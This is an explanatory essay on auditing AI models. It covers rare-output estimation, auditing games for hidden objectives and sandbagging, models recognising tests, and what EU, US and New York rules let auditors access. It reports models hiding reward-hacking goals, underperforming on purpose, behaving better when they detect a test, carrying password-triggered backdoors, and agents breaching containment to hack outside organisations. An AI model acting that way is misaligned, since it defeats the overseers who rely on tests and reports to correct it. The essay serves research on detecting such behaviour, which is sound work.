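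The survey's conclusion applies only to methods that entrants chose to publish. The organisers removed two entries with implausibly low errors from the public ranking. The entry that then took first place had a squared error about a quarter of the lowest in the published write-ups, but its author had not explained how it worked, so it may or may not use sampling. At 32 layers, the published evidence favours running the network on well-chosen inputs. This counts against ARC's expectations but doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about networks of fixed depth as their width grows.

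### Trained networks

Auditors need estimates for trained networks, whose weights are not random. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because low-order cumulants capture most of what matters for estimating the average output, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important.

An estimator that tracks only means and covariances can miss dependences among three or more variables, as exclusive-or again shows. Let A and B be independent fair coin tosses with values of 1 or −1, and let C be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is zero. The estimator would therefore treat all three as independent and predict that ABC equals 1 half the time, when it always equals 1. In a random network, such dependences among units are usually weak, but training may create strong ones, among any number of units, because they help with the task. The estimator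 then has to be told which of the enormous number of high-order cumulants to track.

By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training had set only the final weights. Even tiny trained networks have been hard to understand. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and substantial effort had not been enough to understand one with 432. Fully understanding a network is harder than estimating one average well, but ARC thinks its estimators will need something close to full understanding, even if an algorithm and not a person does the understanding.

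The best evidence on rare outputs of trained language models also favours running them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small transformers would choose a particular unlikely token on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They compared two methods. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, runs the model on more of those, and corrects for the oversampling. If the search makes an event 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts for a thousandth as much. The other method fits a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the tail. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

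Importance sampling needs to find inputs that come close to triggering the event. It would fail on Felten's hash program, because there is no way to tell whether one input is closer than another to making it print "Drat". A model that misbehaved only when given a secret password could be just as hard to search. Extrapolating from activations doesn't require a triggering input, but it assumes that the tail of the distribution can be predicted from the rest, which might not be true of a model with a password. ARC hopes that an explanation of the weights, which neither method attempts, would reveal the mechanism behind the password.

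In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes four steps. Researchers would monitor training to detect each new piece of structure, turn it into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate. If this worked, nobody would need to observe even one failure. Each step depends on the one before, and ARC has yet to demonstrate the first for networks of practical size.

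In a 2025 series of posts, David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, questioned whether the programme could succeed. The posts discuss how hard it is to find explanations for trained networks and to use them to estimate low probabilities. Winer replies that the critique predates much of the current agenda, including the problems that grew out of the matching sampling principle. This is a fair point about the details, and ARC now has a clearer standard for judging its progress. But the principle states the difficulty of finding explanations more precisely without removing it.

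The estimates also need a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as examples where one is available. A company that runs a chatbot has only a record of what people have typed, and Wu and colleagues list extending their methods to such inputs as an open problem.

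## A language model with a hidden objective, audited with and without its weights

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software designed to mislead auditors, unlike the random networks in the previous experiments. Regulators measured the cars' exhaust in laboratories, where a car runs in place through a published pattern of speeds. The engine software used sensor readings to infer whether such a test was under way. When the readings didn't indicate a test, the software switched off some of the emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of circumventing its tests.

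The software would detect the laboratory test every time, so repeating the test could not expose the difference. Measuring exhaust on the road could reveal it, because a car in ordinary traffic does not follow the laboratory's pattern. Such measurements also led to a European investigation of Fiat Chrysler, whose cars emitted considerably more on the road than in the official tests.

Exhaust measurements don't reveal the cause. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, found it by static analysis of the compiled engine software, with help from the supplier's technical documents, which car enthusiasts had been trading. They then wrote a program that searched 926 versions of the software for Volkswagen's mechanism and found a potential *defeat device*, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406.

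The supplier, Bosch, had written the code, and carmakers adapted it to each vehicle by setting numerical constants. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had created the mechanisms and that Volkswagen and Fiat had switched them on. Someone who read the code without the constants would have learned that a car could cheat, but not whether it did. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, drew a lesson for regulators in a UC San Diego news release: "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." (A dynamometer is the laboratory fixture that holds the car.)

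An auditor of a language model may face the same problem with less human-written code to read. An analyst can find a written condition in engine software, but a language model's response to a test depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote.

### An audit with a known answer

Auditors of an ordinary language model can't be sure what they missed, because nobody has a full list of its faults. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model with a known fault, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed such games as a way to check auditing methods. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means getting high marks from whatever grades the model's answers, even in ways its makers did not want. Three of the four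 teams of auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The result shows that people can uncover an objective that a model was trained to hide. Three of the four attempts succeeded, but four are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

Four teams are also too few to compare different kinds of access. If one team works without the weights and only one team fails, it will be that team one time in four by chance, even if access makes no difference. The teams may also differ in skill. The game included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

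People who have learned a model's hidden objective cannot repeat the audit, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found the same model's hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and that it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

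According to Anthropic, interpretability (the study of what a model's internal activations represent) and a search engine for the training data were key to the agents' successes. So access beyond ordinary queries helped in this game, although part of the help came from the data and not from the weights. The researchers had also used the game to develop their agents, which may have inflated the results.

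### Success rates on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights Meta had published, and trained copies of it to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. They trained each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

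An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets included one other tool. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Kind of access | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5 |
| Target continues many raw texts written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0 |
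| Target writes users' messages in many settings chosen by a helper model | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Target continues answers that a helper model has begun | Black-box | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without the helper | Black-box | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9 |
| Altering activations to push the target towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 |

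The agent did best with black-box tools. The top three all relied on a second language model to write a wide range of inputs. Without that second model, the agent often neglected the techniques. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. Another tool made the model write users' messages, and it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

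The tool with the top score, 58 per cent overall, succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on models trained with documents, which implies only about 31 per cent on those trained with conversations. On the hardest group, models trained with conversations and the stronger method of training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The results varied in the same way for the five white-box tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. Together, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group. They made little difference on conversation-trained models with weaker concealment, and lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on both groups with stronger concealment. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

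The agent sometimes failed because it did not follow up on useful evidence. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, one interpretability tool identified features related to the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The tools also caused some failures, because models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

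Some of the winning tools are "black-box" only in the sense that they don't need the weights. They do need an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's answer or send raw text outside the usual chat format. With only a public chat window, an auditor's result would be closer to the 35.5 per cent.

### Whether the test models are realistic

All these rates depend on how researchers train the models with hidden faults. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that this training can damage a model in ways that affect an audit. It compares two models that had learned the same quirk about baking cakes. Both showed the quirk in about 71 per cent of cases, but one still chatted normally while the other repeated itself.

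They then applied the *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It produced words related to the quirk more often for the undamaged model. Across 19 models with various quirks, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. This correlation can't establish the cause, but it suggests that some comparisons may understate what white-box tools could do on an undamaged commercial model.

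The comparisons may also overstate how much access to the weights helps. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave an obvious trace in its activations, which a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might not. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

### False alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether auditors can detect sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it could. At the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which ones sandbagged. Two did, and the other three were included because an auditor could otherwise catch every sandbagging model, without error, by accusing them all.

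The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using *probes*, simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three innocent ones. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models further, and got two right, the same score as if they had accused every model.

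The probes correctly flagged deception in one sandbagging model and did better on it than black-box methods. But they also falsely flagged harmless habits that the first team had added, such as overusing double negatives.

Further training was the most effective method. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability on that test. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This hardly matters to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do, because the training reveals its ability in either case.

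Auditors did much better when the models made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on two harmless models and three that had been trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. One person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. Each study had five models, so the difference between two and five correct answers is only suggestive. Taylor and colleagues say their game can't support statistical estimates.

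### Models that recognise tests

Current language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that were "test".

They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results were between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's models, the newest did best. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which more capable ones have since replaced.

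Part of the models' ability to tell tests from real use may be a response to writing style. Models were more likely to judge a transcript to be real use if a Claude model had written the answers in it, and the writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real transcripts. Li and colleagues correct for this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models and found that a simple classifier could use them to separate test prompts from real ones in all six.

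Being able to recognise a test does not mean that a model behaves differently in one. If it does, the error can be large, and more testing will not remove it. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10 per cent of tasks, but in only 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80 per cent of an auditor's tests. The auditor will measure a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

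Another ten thousand tests would reduce the sampling error and make the auditor more confident in the estimate of 2.8 per cent, even though the rate in use is 10 per cent. Tests could also overestimate the rate, because a model might behave worse in a simulation if it treats the consequences as unreal.

Developers began to report the problem several model generations ago. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that recognising tests contributed to the model's low rate of deception. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them so often.

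Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on test awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic described the rates of test awareness in its model Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, released in the autumn, the company used interpretability tools to look for awareness in the model's activations. These tools linked awareness to a specific choice the model made in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

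cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports those figures and complains that they leave out what an outsider most needs. They don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, since two models with the same 43 per cent could differ enormously in how far their test results predict their behaviour in use.

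In a small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a statement that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author calls the work tentative. It used one task, and telling a model that it is being tested differs from leaving it to work that out.

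In September 2026, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add a similar caution about its own results. The revised card states that seeing no failures in OpenAI's tests does not establish that the model is reliable. It also states that readers should take the findings on test awareness into account.

Auditors can make tests more realistic so that a model is less likely to recognise them. Several research groups have also changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering activations associated with recognising a test. An auditor could compare how a model acts before and after such a change, but would need access to the activations and would still have to run the model.

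### The argument over white-box access

Casper and colleagues made the general case against relying on black-box audits in 2024, before most of these experiments. They argue that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows which inputs they will try can correct the model's answers to those and leave the underlying fault in place. Black-box testers also can't separate a model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer, which matters if someone later runs the model without the filter.

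They also list techniques that queries alone do not allow:

- *Gradient-based attacks* calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then follow those changes towards a failure. This is usually much faster than trying inputs blindly.
- *Fine-tuning*, or further training, can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show.
- *Interpretability* tools examine the internal mechanism behind an answer.

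Later evidence supports the second of these best. Taylor and colleagues' auditors fell far short of a reliable verdict when they questioned the models, but training on a single example then restored every sandbagging model's performance. The evidence for interpretability is mixed. Interpretability helped Anthropic's agents find the hidden objective in the original auditing game, but it gave no overall advantage on the 56 models, and the probes produced false positives.

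Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and note in its defence that it works for any kind of model. They write that because the auditor observes the system's actual outputs instead of an interpretation of its internals, the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is true of a system that gives the same answer to the same input in the same conditions. But behaviour on test inputs may not predict behaviour on real ones, and the prediction is much less reliable for models that recognise tests.

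Casper and colleagues' paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, is closer to Cen and Alur's position than its title suggests. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more than query access, and Cen and Alur leave open when stronger access is necessary. A company's worry that auditors might leak its weights need not rule out white-box access. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it, which would allow every white-box technique the paper lists.

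Most of those techniques also involve running the model. Activations exist only during a forward pass, and computing a gradient starts with one. Auditors can see a fine-tuned model's hidden ability only when someone gives it a task. All five white-box tools in AuditBench read or altered activations while the model processed text, so the agents with white-box access never predicted behaviour from the weights alone. Experiments like these provide evidence about how much auditors should be able to see while a model runs, but little about static analysis. Engineers have used static analysis successfully on engine software and small aircraft networks, but nobody has yet made it work on a whole language model.

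### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, tests that find no failures give only an upper limit on its failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the rate itself by recording how close each question comes to producing a failure.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer today may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Let p be the chance that a particular question produces the unwanted behaviour in one attempt. Most questions have a tiny p, and a few have a much larger one. Asking more questions tends to turn up a worse one, and Jones and colleagues found that the worst p grows in a regular way. Roughly, for the worst of n questions,

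−ln p = C · n^(−d),

where C and d are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest values of p in a small test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also estimates the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

In the made-up example below, each tenfold increase in the number of questions reduces −ln p by a quarter. The auditor measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

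| Number of questions | −ln p for the worst question | Chance of failure per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

An auditor who asked each of the first thousand questions once would almost certainly see no failures. The forecast is that a hundred thousand questions would probably include one that produces a failure about once in every 160 attempts.

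Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent of the time for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would still rather have such a forecast than a clean test with no estimate of what would happen over more questions.

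The method needs more than a record of answers, because measuring a chance of 1 in 163,000 by repetition would mean asking one question hundreds of thousands of times. The researchers instead mostly calculated p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Auditors can do the same without full access to the weights if the company lets them see those probabilities. The method also covers broader kinds of behaviour than the Alignment Research Center's work on small language models, which dealt with single unlikely tokens.

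The forecast's main assumption is that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source. That assumption fails when people adapt their requests to the model's replies, or when the model behaves differently because it detects a test. The forecast would also miss a failure that depends on a secret password. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, the maker of some kinds of model can plant behaviour that no one could find in a feasible amount of time, either by reading the weights or by testing the model.

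## What the law lets auditors and regulators see and run

Knowing which method suits a question helps an examiner only if the company must provide what the method requires. Laws and voluntary agreements give examiners five kinds of access, in different combinations: reading documents, reading source code, obtaining weights, querying the model and observing the system in use.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

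The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 74 gives the national authorities that enforce these requirements full access to a system's documentation and to the data its makers used to train and test it. Under Article 74(13), an authority can see the source code only if it gives reasons for its request, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already exhausted testing and checks of the data and documents or found them insufficient.

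Under the Act, running a system therefore comes before reading its code. The Commission's 2021 draft required only that access to the code be necessary and that the request for it be reasoned. Legislators later added the condition about testing, which brought the text closer to what Google had lobbied for.

Testing a system before examining its source code makes sense for questions about rates. An authority that wants to know how often a system refuses applicants from one district should run it on applications, and the source code would add little. But no amount of testing can guarantee how a system behaves on every input, so an authority that needs such a guarantee could reasonably argue from the start that testing is insufficient. Testing first would also be awkward in a case like Volkswagen's, where the software was built to pass the official test.

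A bigger weakness is that Article 74(13) refers to source code, and the training code of a learned model does not contain its decision rule. Annex VII of the Act deals with this better. It lets *notified bodies*, the organisations that certify some systems before sale, run their own tests if the company's tests don't satisfy them. When all other reasonable means have failed, they can also request the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", which means the weights. But this applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems.

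Most of these powers have little to apply to yet, because the 2026 amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, an authority can hardly show that it needs source code to check compliance with those requirements.

### General-purpose models

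The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and the European Commission enforces these itself. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if these don't show whether a company is complying or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU.

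For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which app developers use to send queries. It can also request "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it does not have to exhaust testing first. Article 92 does not mention weights, although its wording is broad enough for the Commission to argue that it covers them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

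Companies have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. An independent panel of scientists, appointed in June, contributed questions.

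These are requests for information, which the companies answer in writing. The Commission's account mentions no evaluation in which officials or their experts ran a model. Officials can learn from written answers what a company knows about past incidents, but not about failures the company has missed.

The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, a question Euronews has raised. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could say that its agent was still in a test when it attacked someone else's computers, and the Commission could reply that the test was by then taking place in real-world conditions. If the company's argument prevailed, the law would be weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

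### Recommendation systems under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission broader powers over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, the Commission can make a company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including its recommendation system. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter a company's premises and demand access to algorithms and explanations of how they work. Under Article 72, it can order access to databases and algorithms while monitoring compliance. None of these articles requires the Commission to run a system before reading its code.

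The Commission has combined several kinds of access. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and any recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about future changes. It also requested access to some of X's commercial interfaces to study how content spreads. A year later, it extended its investigation to X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok.

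This combination suits a system that changes often. The documents and code can reveal what the company meant to change, while the interfaces and databases show what users then saw, which X's own code releases couldn't.

The Act also requires large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, such as threats to elections. An auditor could use such data to measure what a feed showed real users, including how their earlier choices affected it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

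### New York City's audits of outcomes

The bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 rely on a tool's results alone, so the auditor does not have to see any code or weights. Since July 2023, employers in the city have not been allowed to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

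The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by sex and by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the share of the group that scores above the median replaces the selection rate.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 75 of 300 men. The selection rates are 20 and 25 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so a ratio of exactly 0.8 would not count as one. But the gap of 5 percentage points is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the gap would be over four standard errors, but the published ratio would still be 0.8.

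Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio for a tool. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, and let an employer using a tool for the first time rely on other employers' results. The average describes the wrong population if the employer's own applicants differ from those in the data.

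Compliance seems to be low, although the law makes it hard to measure. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide whether their tools do either, so a searcher who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

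In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected candidates rarely know what software the employer used.

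These failures concern who has to be audited and who checks. They don't show that measuring outcomes is a poor method, because employers could ignore a law about source code just as easily.

### State laws on third-party audits

In 2026 three states passed laws about outside audits of AI developers. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year and to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the audit results.

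California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

The Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to accounting firms and says they will check that a developer follows its safety procedures and obeys the law. Those checks are useful, but they assess the company's conduct. A developer could run every test in its plan and pass the audit without giving the auditor any estimate of how often the model does something dangerous. Whether the Illinois audits help predict a model's behaviour will depend on what the developer has promised to measure and whether auditors can repeat the measurements.

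### The federal arrangements

Federal rules changed several times between June and November 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could have access to top models for up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

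The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the government is in practice running a licensing system. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't compare the government's tests with what the EU's rules allow.

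The White House would rather leave most of the work to the industry. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an official argues that the companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

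The accord asks for independent assessment without defining who may do it or what counts as independent. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the point is sound. An assessor could test a model with a few hundred queries about one kind of risk and write a favourable report, which customers might assume covers the whole model.

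### Trade agreements

Countries have also limited their own power to demand source code. Under Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government can't demand the source code of another member country's software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of its import, sale or use. A regulator or court can still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding if it protects the code from disclosure. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower clause that covers only mass-market software and doesn't mention algorithms.

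A regulator investigating one lender could probably use the exception. A law that made every seller hand over its code to a private auditor each year would be harder to defend. Neither clause prevents a government from requiring companies to answer queries, so both favour testing.

It is unclear how the clauses apply to weights. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because nobody writes them, and the training code does not express the rule they contain. Read literally, the clauses could leave a government freer to demand the weights than the training code, which is much less informative. Companies would surely contest that reading. The United States has itself become less committed to such clauses, and in 2023 it withdrew its support for one in World Trade Organization talks.

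### What assessors are asking for

People who assess the most advanced models now want much more than query access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of assessors, set out its conditions in a letter signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, among others. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum wanted evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's own assessors, as well as access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

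METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, is a member of the coalition. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six people received company hardware and a place to work, and could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

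The older terms were much more restrictive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning from an internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. A reader of such a report can find gaps in its argument but can't check whether its evidence is right.

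METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is based on a pilot in which four developers shared internal models and other non-public material. The report acknowledges that companies had the option of a "silent exit" and that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. METR concluded that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose.

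METR has also published a proposal for keeping people outside the companies better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Internal transcripts are one possible source of this information, since they record what a model did in real work inside the company, where there were fewer signs of a test. Assessors may also need to run many queries. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, they would need three million runs without one, by the rule of three.

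In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research asks for outsiders to be allowed to examine the training process, including checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the model's recorded attempts at training tasks, its reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. This is plausible, because a model may pursue such goals openly early in training and later learn to hide them. An assessor would still have to run the checkpoints to find out whether this had happened.

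Some failures lie outside the model. METR's *Updates* describes how an employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, also a non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. They could not have found these in the model's weights, because the monitoring is part of the deployed system.

More material does not always make a better audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. Chiodo also wants them to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign of being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, whose non-profit lab Transluce has found that models adapt to who appears to be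 asking, objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and they disagree about what the audit is for. Sampling real use works well for measuring how often a known problem currently occurs, but developers need experiments to warn them of unknown ones.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic concern about auditing. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. An AI auditor with every transcript and checkpoint might still have no agreed standard to apply, whereas an accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules.

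### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have reasons to withhold material. Anthropic writes that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Amodei's proposal let the company redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strong for instructions that would help someone make a weapon, but "proprietary" is a broad word, and the company would decide what it covers.

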